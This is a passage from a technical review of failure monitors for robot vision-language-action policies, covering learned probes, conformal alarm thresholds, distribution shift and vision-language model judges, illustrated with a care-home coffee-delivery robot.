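with $y_i = 1$ for a failed rollout and 0 for a success. The highest possible score at step $t$ is $t$, so minimising $L$ pushes scores towards their maximum in failed rollouts and towards zero in successful ones. Training typically takes less than a minute. A second version replaces the running sum with an LSTM, a network with a memory, and performs similarly.

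Such a monitor can score well in simulated tests for the wrong reason. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that supplied most of the tests, ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failures run to a time limit, so elapsed time alone would separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues scored every LIBERO rollout at the time when the shortest rollout for its task ended. On tasks absent from the training data, SAFE reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.780 across four combinations of policy and benchmark. The best alternative, which compared the current features with stored features from earlier successes and failures, scored 0.739.

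SAFE's results on a real arm were weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and held out three tasks at a time. SAFE scored 0.868 on tasks it had trained on but only 0.642 on new ones, where the best alternative scored 0.603. A score of 0.642 means that in about 36 of every 100 pairs of a success and a failure, SAFE would rate the success as more likely to be the failure. Plots of the model's features on the real arm also lacked the failure zone that had motivated the method, perhaps because the arm failed in more varied ways on these tasks.

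Using one label for the whole rollout may be part of the problem. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the training loss treats the good grasp as a sign of failure too. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train their probe to score the riskiest moment of a failed rollout higher than the riskiest moment of a successful one. A second term in the loss keeps scores low before the sharpest jump and high after it. They report balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm. Their probe scored 0.914 and 0.972 on two sets of new tasks with a real arm, compared with 0.797 and 0.878 for SAFE. The improvement looks large, but these tasks were probably easier to monitor than those in SAFE's own real-arm tests, where SAFE did much worse.

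On one simulated benchmark, SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first time step, before the robot had done much. Such early alarms may mean that the probe is recognising starting scenes that are difficult for the policy. That is useful for deciding whether to begin a task, but it is only weak evidence that the probe would detect a cup slipping halfway through.

### Monitoring without failures or internal access

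SAFE's tests on real robot arms used 390 failed rollouts. In a care home, each failure could mean a spilled drink, so there is a strong case for monitors that learn only from successful rollouts.

Progress Probes do this by estimating how much of the task remains. Bhardwaj and colleagues label each moment $t$ of a successful rollout of length $T$ with the share of time left, $1 - t/T$. They then fit a linear function of the policy's internal features to predict that label. In operation, the monitor compares the estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the share that should remain given the average length $\mu_T$ of a successful rollout:

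$$s_t = \hat{\zeta}_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big).$$

If a delivery usually takes 40 seconds, half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the estimate of the fraction remaining is 0.8 at that point, the score is 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule. Because the formula includes elapsed time, a delivery that is merely slow also scores high. For example, a delivery with a tenth of the task left after 60 seconds scores 0.6. A plain timer would be a useful comparison, but the study did not include one.

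The probe scored 0.909 on the six simulated tasks and 0.900 on tasks held out of training. SAFE, which also trained on 300 failures, scored 0.930 and 0.896. However, the probe was slow to flag failures. At a 5% false alarm rate, it had flagged none a quarter of the way through the rollout, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end.

The results from real robot arms are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each moment of 120 rollouts and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.78 for their probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. But the scores for the six individual tasks average 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, which reverses the order. The reported averages may pool the moments from all tasks. On pouring coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 when its training data included that task and 0.84 when it did not. Training on a task should not make a monitor so much worse at it, so ten successes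 and ten failures per task are probably too few to rank monitors on any single task.

ActProbe needs no access to the policy's internals, which suits a robot owner who buys a policy from a vendor. It measures the disagreement between successive plans and the overall size of the planned motions, since failing robots often make oversized corrections. A small network estimates the probability of failure from these two signals, the instruction and the elapsed time. Unlike Progress Probes, it needs failed rollouts for training. On new simulated tasks, it reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.738 using only the first quarter of each rollout, compared with 0.648 for SAFE. It relies heavily on the instruction. On simulated coffee-making tasks, replacing the instruction with a description of an unrelated task cut its score from 0.823 to 0.400.

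Huang and colleagues then tested ActProbe on a real humanoid, using a version trained in simulation. It judged 11 of 24 attempts correctly, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for a single-sample version of STAC. But the better of two fixed rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right at least 12 times.

### Combining two signals

FIPER raises an alarm only when its novelty and entropy scores both exceed their thresholds over a recent period. An unfamiliar cup causes no alarm if the planned actions are clear, nor does a brief hesitation in a familiar kitchen. On three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER predicted 91% of failures but also raised false alarms in 35% of successes. If one delivery in ten failed, 100 deliveries would produce about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. The 91% comes from a type of threshold that FIPER's statistical guarantee does not cover.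 With a type it does cover, the false alarm rate fell to 16% and the detection rate to 72%. Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings by its results on these five tasks, so performance on other tasks may be worse.

Requiring both signals helped FIPER. When either signal alone could raise the alarm, with the same type of threshold as in the 91% result, the system caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

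VLA-FAIL lets either signal raise the alarm because its two scores tend to catch different failures. The disagreement score works well when the robot makes fast, jerky motions. The feature distance works better when the robot keeps repeating a failed grasp, since the repeated plans may agree with each other. Seligmann and colleagues tested two policies on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts for each policy and task. The combination ranked among the three best methods nearly every time, but it can do worse than the stronger signal alone when the other signal is weak. For one policy on a kitchen task, the disagreement score alone reached 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with detection rate, while the feature distance reached 0.62 and the combination reached 0.74.

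### Features with names

The monitors so far produce a risk score but do not explain it. A single feature rarely has a clear meaning, because a policy spreads each quantity over many features and mixes many quantities in each one. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites a feature vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $u_i$, only a few of which are active at once, by minimising

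$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \quad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

The first term keeps the sum close to the original, and the second penalises activity, so that most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to build a monitor called MIND. A direction gets the name "gripper near the bowl", for example, only if the gripper is near the bowl almost every time the direction is active, and it keeps the name only if this still holds on new rollouts. A linear model then turns the recent activity of the named directions into a failure score, which divides exactly into a contribution from each one. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND can report that the robot is closing its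 gripper too early.

In simulation with the VLA π0.5, MIND detected 99% of failures with a 3% false alarm rate, while a monitor using all the raw features detected 95% with a 6% false alarm rate. In a separate check, MIND raised an alarm 10 to 28 steps after the failure began. A timer set to go off once a rollout had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps. The explanations were less reliable, giving the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failures by OpenVLA, another policy. The names given to directions can also mislead. When the researchers forced a direction named for one movement to stay active in π0.5, the arm moved the opposite way.

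On a real arm that had to place a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, the best version of MIND caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. It typically detected failures two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 94% for the detection rate and from 0.3% to 53% for the false alarm rate. Even with 100 failures and the same share caught, the interval for the detection rate would be about 63% to 81%. The basic version of MIND did not clearly beat chance on this task or on a second one, stacking cups. On the cup task, the best version caught every failure on the second cup and none on the first.

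### What each monitor requires

| Monitor | What it uses | Failed rollouts for training? | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Features | No | A second network, well under 1 ms |
| STAC | Many sampled plans | No | Ten samples slow the policy 1.5 to 2.2 times |
| FIPER | Features and many sampled plans | No | Sampling, as for STAC |
| VLA-FAIL | Features and successive plans | No, but needs the policy's fine-tuning data | 1.3% to 2.2% |
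| SAFE | Features | Yes | Under 1 ms |
| ActProbe | Successive plans and the instruction | Yes | About 3 ms |
| Progress Probes | Features | No | About 0.03 ms |
| MIND | Features | Yes, with the stages of the task labelled | An autoencoder at each step |

An owner without access to the policy's internals has to rely on its planned actions. ActProbe is the obvious candidate if failed rollouts are available, and the plain disagreement score if they are not. Developers who have the policy's weights but few recorded failures can use VLA-FAIL or a progress probe. For developers who have the weights and many recorded failures on the tasks the robot will do, a trained probe is probably the best choice, since SAFE did well on familiar tasks even on a real arm. No method is a safe choice for new tasks yet. Trained probes and progress probes lost little performance in simulation, but the real-arm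 results range from SAFE's 0.642 to Park and colleagues' much better figures, and the studies used different tasks and measures.

A monitor's reaction time includes the wait for new information as well as the computing time in the table. Most of these monitors get new information only when the policy plans again, which for π0 happens every 0.5 or 0.8 seconds. If the cup starts to slip just after an observation, the monitor's inputs will not change for up to 0.8 seconds. The example requirement for a slipping cup allowed 0.05 seconds, so a fast grip or force sensor would still have to detect the slip.

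### When the policy is confidently wrong

If the resident asks for tea and the robot smoothly delivers coffee, the monitor would not raise an alarm, because the kitchen looks familiar, successive plans agree and the task advances at its usual pace. Seligmann and colleagues report that VLA-FAIL can miss failures such as ignoring an instruction or confidently stopping. Some of the policies that Gao and colleagues reviewed kept making the same motions even when testers changed the scene or the instruction. Such a policy's plans may always agree with each other, which would give it a high consistency score.

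A trained probe has a better chance of detecting the mistake, because the features may contain some trace of it. But the probe can find that trace only if its training data included similar mistakes. If the policy completely misses a child in the doorway, its features may contain no information about the child. This is a severe form of the shared blind spot problem, because the monitor has no other information about the scene.

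SAFE can also miss dangerous behaviour because its training labels record only whether the robot completed its task. If a robot hands scalding coffee to a drowsy resident, the rollout counts as a success, so SAFE's training loss would push the risk score for that handover towards zero. Relabelling such rollouts as failures would correct this, provided that someone checks the successful rollouts for dangerous behaviour.

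Sentinel pairs STAC with a VLM to catch failures in which the policy's actions remain consistent. The VLM uses video of the robot to assess whether the task is progressing.

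## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its risk score crosses a threshold. If engineers set the threshold too low, the robot keeps stopping during deliveries that would have gone well, and if they set it too high, the monitor gives no warning before the robot spills coffee. To interpret a score, such as a running sum of 13, engineers need to know what successful deliveries usually score. Conformal prediction, the usual method for monitors of learned policies, uses those past scores to set a threshold with a stated false alarm rate.

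### From past scores to a threshold

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs successful rollouts that engineers did not use to train the monitor. They run the monitor on each rollout and record only the highest score, because a single score above the threshold would stop the robot. If they instead chose a threshold that 5% of individual moments exceed, and the moments were independent, a delivery with 50 moments would raise a false alarm 92% of the time.

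Let $n$ be the number of rollouts and $\alpha$ the false alarm rate that engineers will accept. They sort the $n$ peaks from lowest to highest and use the one at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 rollouts and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is $20 \times 0.95 = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used exactly these numbers for a surgical robot.

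To see why this works, suppose the robot makes a 20th successful delivery under the same conditions as the first 19. Each of the 20 deliveries is equally likely to have the highest peak, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is the new one. That is the only case in which the new delivery crosses the threshold. More generally, the new peak is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it causes a false alarm only if its rank is above $k$:

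$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Ties aside, the argument assumes only that the old and new rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It therefore holds regardless of the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the monitor.

Using $n+1$ instead of $n$ matters when there are few rollouts. With 20 rollouts, the formula gives rank 20, while the plain 95th percentile gives rank 19 and a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the uncorrected percentile in its failure detector, so it treats its false alarm level as approximate. With fewer than 19 rollouts, the formula for a 5% rate gives a rank higher than the number of rollouts, so the only valid threshold is one that never raises an alarm. A 1% rate needs at least 99 rollouts.

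### Thresholds that change during a rollout

Some scores, such as SAFE's running sum, naturally rise as a task proceeds. Suppose a normal delivery adds 0.1 per step for 50 steps, and the highest peak among the calibration rollouts is 8. If something goes wrong at step 10 and the score starts rising by 0.8 per step, it will take nine more steps to pass 8, or 4.5 seconds at half a second per step.

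A time-varying band avoids much of this delay. At each moment, engineers calculate the average and spread of the scores from successful rollouts. For each calibration rollout, they then find the largest deviation above the average, relative to the spread at that moment. They rank these deviations as they would rank peaks and use the one at the chosen rank to set the band's height above the average. *Foresight* (2026) builds its adaptive threshold this way. If the band in the example lies 3 above the average throughout, the alarm comes after five steps, or 2.5 seconds.

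The band has two drawbacks that a constant threshold avoids. Römer and colleagues split their calibration rollouts in two, using one part for the average and the other for the width, which leaves fewer rollouts for the ranking. The band also relies on deliveries following roughly the same schedule. A robot that waits for a resident to pass may be compared with the wrong part of the band when it moves again, and a delivery that outlasts every calibration rollout continues past the end of the band.

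### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they collect only one. With 19 rollouts, the true false alarm rate exceeds 11% whenever all 19 peaks come from the lowest-scoring 89% of successes. This has probability $0.89^{19} \approx 0.11$, so about one calibration set in ten gives a false alarm rate above 11%. By the same reasoning, 38% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%.

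In general, if the scores are independent and continuous, the share of new successes that stay below the threshold follows a Beta$(k,\, n+1-k)$ distribution (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*). Its spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes about four times as many. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration examples. With a 10% target for false alarms, that typically gives an actual rate between 8% and 12%.

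Engineers who cannot collect 1,000 rollouts can choose a more cautious rank. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) selects the rank so that the bound holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular calibration set used. This is possible only if $(1-\alpha)^n$ is no larger than the accepted chance of drawing a set for which the bound fails. For a 5% false alarm rate with 90% confidence, engineers need at least 45 successful rollouts, and with exactly 45 they must use the largest peak.

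The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If 10% of deliveries happen at night, when camera images are poor, a 5% rate could mean no false alarms by day and false alarms in half of night deliveries. Engineers can set a separate threshold for night deliveries, but each group then needs at least 19 rollouts of its own.

Most importantly, the guarantee does not cover the share of failures caught. A monitor that output random numbers would meet the 5% target and catch only about 5% of failures. Engineers can instead calibrate on dangerous cases rather than successes. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to bound the share of unsafe situations that occur without a warning, and tested the method on driver warnings and robotic grasping. With $N$ unsafe examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee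 is $1/(N+1)$, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate therefore takes at least 19 unsafe examples. If 2% of deliveries fail, collecting 19 failures would take about 950 deliveries. The resulting threshold would carry no guarantee about false alarms.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) calibrate both rates together in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They test candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures and keep those that meet both targets at a stated confidence level. They count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by the time someone would need to intervene. Both targets held in every run for which the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the other methods they tested. The method needs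 failed rollouts with the time of failure marked, which many developers do not have.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor that meets its targets can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the robots in a care home make 200 deliveries a day, 2% of them fail, and the monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. On an average day, it catches 3.6 of the 4 failures and raises 9.8 false alarms in the 196 successes. The share of alarms that are real is

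$$\frac{3.6}{3.6+9.8} \approx 27\%.$$

This problem is easy to miss in laboratory results because researchers usually test with a much higher failure rate. If half the rollouts failed, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The share of alarms that are real also falls as the policy improves. If only one delivery in 200 failed, about 8% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If an unlucky calibration set led to an 11% false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would drop from the original 27% to 14%.

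If three out of four alarms are false, care-home staff may start to dismiss them, and would then stop fewer failures than the 90% the system detects. For half the alarms to be real at a 2% failure rate, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1.8%. Calibrating the threshold to that rate takes at least 54 successful rollouts, and a higher threshold would probably also lower the detection rate.

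### Choosing between early warnings and false alarms

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. In the running-sum example, a band 3 above the average raised the alarm 2.5 seconds after the fault. A band 1 above the average would raise it after one second, but more of the successful deliveries would also cross it and set off false alarms. If harm follows two seconds after the fault and the robot needs a second to respond, the higher band raises the alarm too late, however few false alarms it causes. The time between fault and harm, less the time the robot needs to respond, therefore limits how high the threshold can be.

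Speed alone is a poor way to compare monitors, because one that raises an alarm at the start of every rollout would be as early as possible. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) makes this point about average detection times. Lee and Har (2026) found in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the monitor with the earliest correct alarms on one group of simulated tasks had a balanced accuracy of 0.509, barely better than chance.

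Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or missed failures matter more. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes a monitor for an inspection robot and accepts some missed failures because it considers avoiding false alarms more critical to safe deployment. Podolinsky and colleagues say that catching failures is arguably more important where one failure could injure someone. Either view can be right, depending on the consequences of a needless stop and a missed failure.

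Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that fail, $F(h)$ the false alarm rate at threshold $h$, and $D(h)$ the share of failures caught in time. The average cost per rollout is

$$(1-p)\,F(h)\,c_{\text{stop}} + p\,\big(1-D(h)\big)\,c_{\text{miss}},$$

where $c_{\text{stop}}$ is the cost of a needless stop and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the harm that a timely alarm would have prevented. The table applies this to the 200 daily deliveries at three illustrative thresholds. It gives daily costs in units of one needless stop.

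| Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Needless stops per day | Misses per day | Cost if a miss equals 5 stops | Cost if a miss equals 20 stops | Cost if a miss equals 200 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 60% | 2.0 | 1.6 | **10** | 34 | 322 |
| Medium | 5% | 90% | 9.8 | 0.4 | 12 | **18** | 90 |
| Low | 20% | 98% | 39.2 | 0.08 | 40 | 41 | **55** |

Going from the medium threshold to the low one adds 29.4 needless stops a day and catches 0.32 more failures. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure is worse than about 92 needless stops. The high threshold may be best for a robot carrying biscuits, since a missed failure would only make a mess, while the low one may be best for a robot carrying scalding coffee, which could burn someone.

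The harm an alarm causes also depends on how the robot responds. Slowing down for two seconds does very little harm, so engineers can set a low threshold for it and a higher one for abandoning the delivery. An abrupt stop that spills the coffee does much more harm, and engineers who counted it as a minor delay would set the threshold too low.

To use the formula, engineers need an estimate of $D(h)$, which requires recorded failures. Without recorded failures, they can choose a threshold based on how many false alarms staff can handle. If staff can attend to ten a day, the false alarm rate can be at most about 5%. The engineers would then know how many needless stops to expect, but not how many failures the monitor would miss.

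### How changed conditions break the guarantee

The counting argument fails if new successes no longer resemble the calibration ones. Suppose peak scores follow a bell curve and the threshold sits at the 95th percentile. If new lamps in the corridor raise every peak by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%. If they lower every peak by the same amount, the rate falls to 0.4%, but the monitor may now miss failures whose scores have dropped too.

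Lee and Har tested how well alarm thresholds work after a scene changes. Their monitor runs a policy alongside four copies with small random changes to their weights and measures how much the planned actions disagree. They set each threshold using 50 ordinary successful runs, then moved the objects in the scene. The monitor's balanced accuracy was 0.902 on one group of tasks and 0.613 on another. On the second group, the four other monitors they tested had balanced accuracies between 0.495 and 0.509. Poor monitor scores and unsuitable thresholds may both have contributed, but the results show that a threshold can work well after one layout change and fail after another.

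New tasks cause the same problem. Podolinsky and colleagues found that on tasks absent from calibration, their false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the other methods they tested. Park and colleagues are more optimistic because their monitor's scores on successful rollouts looked similar on old and new tasks. Comparing these scores is a useful check when moving a threshold to a new task, but it does not restore the guarantee.

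### Training and calibrating for change: SAFECAST

If engineers can guess how conditions will change, they can include those changes in the data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for the SAFE probe. They altered scenes by adding clutter, distracting objects or unfamiliar objects, reworded the instructions, and ran the unchanged policy again. They then added these rollouts to the probe's training data, to the data for setting its threshold, or to both, which let them measure the effect of each addition separately.

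The real-robot tests used a Franka arm with two policies, π0 and π0-FAST. Besides the altered scenes, the test conditions included new tasks, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm. The added data consisted of only 62 rollouts for π0 and 63 for π0-FAST. The simulated tests used π0 and OpenVLA.

The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Each score is an average over nine settings of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

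| Monitor | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.527 | 0.831 | **0.732** | 0.765 |
| Original SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Retrained probe only | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | **0.811** |
| Recalibrated threshold only | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Both | **0.753** | **0.873** | 0.541 | 0.805 |

Retraining the probe helped more than recalibrating in all four columns. On the real arm with π0, it raised the F1 score by 0.175, compared with 0.040 for recalibration. Doing both was slightly worse than retraining alone on both real-arm policies. These scores do not support the paper's suggestion that π0-FAST benefited more from recalibration. Always predicting failure beat every version of the monitor for π0 on the real arm, where more than half of the test rollouts failed, but that rule would be useless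 in a care home because it would stop every delivery.

The study also reports ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.263 to 0.381 for π0 on the real arm after both retraining and recalibration. The researchers computed the area from a limited range of thresholds, so a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the monitor was worse than chance. Recalibration raised π0's ROC-AUC more than retraining did, but part of that gain may come from the new thresholds covering more of the curve, since recalibration doesn't change the risk scores.

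Averages over $\alpha$ also include settings that few operators would choose, such as a 90% false alarm target. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the original SAFE scored 0.153 for π0 on the real arm, which corresponds to catching roughly one failure in eleven. Retraining raised the score to 0.413, recalibration alone lowered it to 0.128, and doing both gave 0.244. Recalibration probably lowered the score because successes in altered scenes have higher risk scores, so adding them to the calibration data raises the threshold. This reduces false alarms but misses more failures. In simulation, however, π0 did best at the same $\alpha$ with both changes, scoring 0.914.

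Engineers facing a new building should therefore retrain the probe on varied rollouts first, then check whether recalibration helps. They may not need many real failures to train it. A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real scenes scored 0.523 on the real arm, against 0.478 for one trained and calibrated only on real data. However, adding changes to lighting, table texture and grammar generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and paraphrases. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. The guarantee would require calibration rollouts that resemble future deliveries, including in how often each kind of change occurs.

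### Signs that a threshold is out of date

A new version of the policy or a replacement camera can change the scale of the risk scores, so either one calls for recalibration before anyone sees a problem. Gradual changes are harder to spot. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons to refit thresholds during long deployments.

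The clearest sign is a change in the number of false alarms. At a true rate of 5%, 196 successful deliveries a day should produce about 10 false alarms, and daily counts between 4 and 16 would be ordinary variation. A week should produce about 69, with ordinary variation between about 52 and 85. Either 110 or 20 in a week would be strong evidence of a change. A threshold based on 19 rollouts may never have had a 5% rate, so engineers should compare later weeks with the first weeks of service instead of the 5% target.

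Engineers can detect drift in the scores before the number of alarms changes much. They can record the median peak score of the first 1,000 successful deliveries and check how many later successes exceed it, which should be about half. If 70 of the next 100 do, the scores have almost certainly shifted, even if none has crossed the threshold. Separate counts for each robot, corridor and time of day can help locate the cause.

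Failures that trigger no alarm are a more serious sign. With four failures a day and 90% detection, the monitor should miss about three a week. If staff find ten, the threshold may be too high for current conditions, or the robot may be failing in ways the monitor cannot detect. Lowering the threshold would help only in the first case.

Alarms complicate these checks because nobody learns whether an interrupted delivery would have succeeded. They also bias recalibration. If the robot abandons every delivery that triggers an alarm, the recorded successes all have peak scores below the old threshold. A new 5% threshold based on them would stop another 5% of the remaining 95%, raising the actual false alarm rate to almost 10%. Each further round would raise it again. Engineers can avoid this by letting the robot continue after alarms on harmless runs, such as deliveries of empty cups, and recording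 the outcomes. Before raising the threshold, they should also find out why scores have risen, because a higher threshold could hide a problem such as a worn gripper.

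## Judging the scene with a second AI model

A robot that smoothly brings coffee to a resident who asked for tea may show no trace of the mistake in its own signals, but a person watching would notice. An outside monitor, like that person, watches what the robot does, using cameras. It needs little or no access to the robot's policy, so the owner can in principle keep using the same monitor when the policy changes.

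Some outside monitors ask a VLM to compare the images with the instruction and judge whether the task is succeeding. Others use a world model to predict what the camera should show next, or what the scene will look like after a proposed action. They raise an alarm if the real scene differs from the prediction or if the predicted scene resembles a failure.

### Asking a VLM whether the robot succeeded

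A VLM judge receives the instruction, several camera frames in time order, and a question such as "Did the robot complete the task?" It can reply with a written explanation or with a single word. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a one-word judge that takes ten frames spread evenly over the attempt, plus the last frame from any other cameras. The model computes a score $z$ for each of the words "true" and "false", and a formula turns the difference into a probability of success:

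$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(z_{\text{true}}-z_{\text{false}})/T\big)}.$$

Chen set $T$ to 0.9 using separate recordings, to bring the probabilities closer to real success rates. With this setting, $p$ is 90% when "true" scores 2 higher than "false". The model writes no reasons, so a verdict takes only 0.26 s on one data-centre graphics processor.

Ten frames from a 40-second delivery are more than 4 seconds apart. If coffee spills between two frames, the judge can detect the spill only if a later frame shows the puddle.

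### How often the judges are right

The broadest test of VLM judges is *FailBench*, from September 2026. It draws on fourteen sources, twelve with real robots and two in simulation, and 1,176 of its 2,197 attempts are failures. About three quarters of the failures happened unintentionally while a policy or a person was controlling the robot. Earlier benchmarks mostly used failures that researchers had staged or had made by editing successful recordings, so a detector could learn to recognise signs of staging or editing instead of the failure itself.

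Each of 13 detectors received the instruction and a recording of the attempt, as video or up to 32 still frames, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, was second with 0.75.

The scores depended heavily on what the judge had to see. On one set of staged errors, such as bad grasps and misplaced objects, Gemini scored 0.90 and Gemma 0.95. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether one part is fully seated in another, they scored 0.60 and 0.58, and no other detector did better. In the coffee task, the judge would probably notice a cup on the wrong table but could easily miss that the gripper is barely holding the handle.

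Five of the detectors were VLMs fine-tuned to recognise robot failures. All five scored below the general models they were based on, although two of the gaps were negligible.

| Failure detector | Its balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy of its base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
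| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian did well only on the two sources that its own developers had released, scoring 0.85 and 0.74. On the other eleven sources that contain both successes and failures, it averaged 0.60, while its base model averaged 0.64. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) notes that AHA, another fine-tuned judge, was trained on demonstrations that a program had altered to create failures. FailBench did not include AHA, but Guardian's results are a good reason to test AHA on natural failures before relying on it.

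RoboFAC reported an accuracy of 80.6% for its failure detector, but about 80% of the attempts in its test were failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored almost the same. On 60 RoboFAC attempts in FailBench, half of them successes, the detector correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

### The bias towards success, and a partial remedy

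FailBench examined some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that the model tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple and it never reaches the bowl, yet Gemma's reasoning states that the apple is clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera angle, but two other views show them on the table, and Gemma again answered "success".

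This was an informal reading of one model, so it is weak evidence about the others. Some scores fit the same pattern, with Gemini catching only 12 of 30 scripted household failures and Gemma 22. But RoboFAC and ViFailback had the opposite bias and called almost everything a failure. Longer reasoning does not appear to fix the problem. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, though harder recordings may prompt longer reasoning.

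A judge biased towards labelling attempts as successful will miss failures when used as a safeguard. Engineers can partly correct this bias if the judge outputs a probability, because they can then calibrate the alarm threshold as they would for any other risk score.

Showing the judge less of the scene also helped a little. A VLM looks at four frames and the instruction, then draws a box around the region that should show the outcome. The judge sees only that region of any fixed camera's view. When Gemini both drew the box and judged, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points to just under 0.80. The change corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on one simulated source, but only from 0.57 to 0.59 on assembly. The best assembly score in any version of the experiment was 0.65, which Gemma reached when the researchers blacked out everything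 outside the box.

### Results with newer models

*FailBench* covers finished recordings, almost all from tabletop arms with simple two-jaw grippers, and it did not test the strongest current models. Chen tested them in October 2026, giving GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 four frames from each attempt. Their balanced accuracy was 92% to 93% on 268 attempts by one type of low-cost arm, the SO-101, and 74% to 79% on 459 attempts from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera.

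Some of this is probably real progress. The 268 attempts come from a collection called ArmnetBench, which also supplied 300 of FailBench's attempts. Without cropping, no FailBench detector scored above 0.80 on those 300. But FailBench's selection included two-arm tasks and only one policy, so it may have been harder.

Chen's judge, RoboJev, is a VLM fine-tuned on 52,598 recordings. On the SO-101 arms it scored 95.2%, compared with 88.1% for the same model before fine-tuning. In the eight other settings it scored 78.2%, slightly below the original model's 79.4%. Fine-tuning therefore seems worthwhile for a type of robot the judge will monitor long-term, but there is no sign that it helps on others. Chen had looked at the test sets during development, so RoboJev's scores may be somewhat too high.

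Even a judge that is 93% accurate would make frequent errors when checking a busy robot. If it were equally accurate on successes and failures, then across the care home's 200 daily deliveries it would catch, on average, 3.7 of the 4 failures and wrongly reject about 14 successes. At 78% accuracy, it would catch 3.1 failures and wrongly reject about 43 successes.

### Judging while the robot is still moving

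A live monitor should be asked questions such as whether the robot is still making progress, as in Sentinel, or whether the scene is becoming dangerous. Asking "Did the robot bring the coffee?" halfway through a delivery doesn't help, because the correct answer is always no, even if the delivery is going well.

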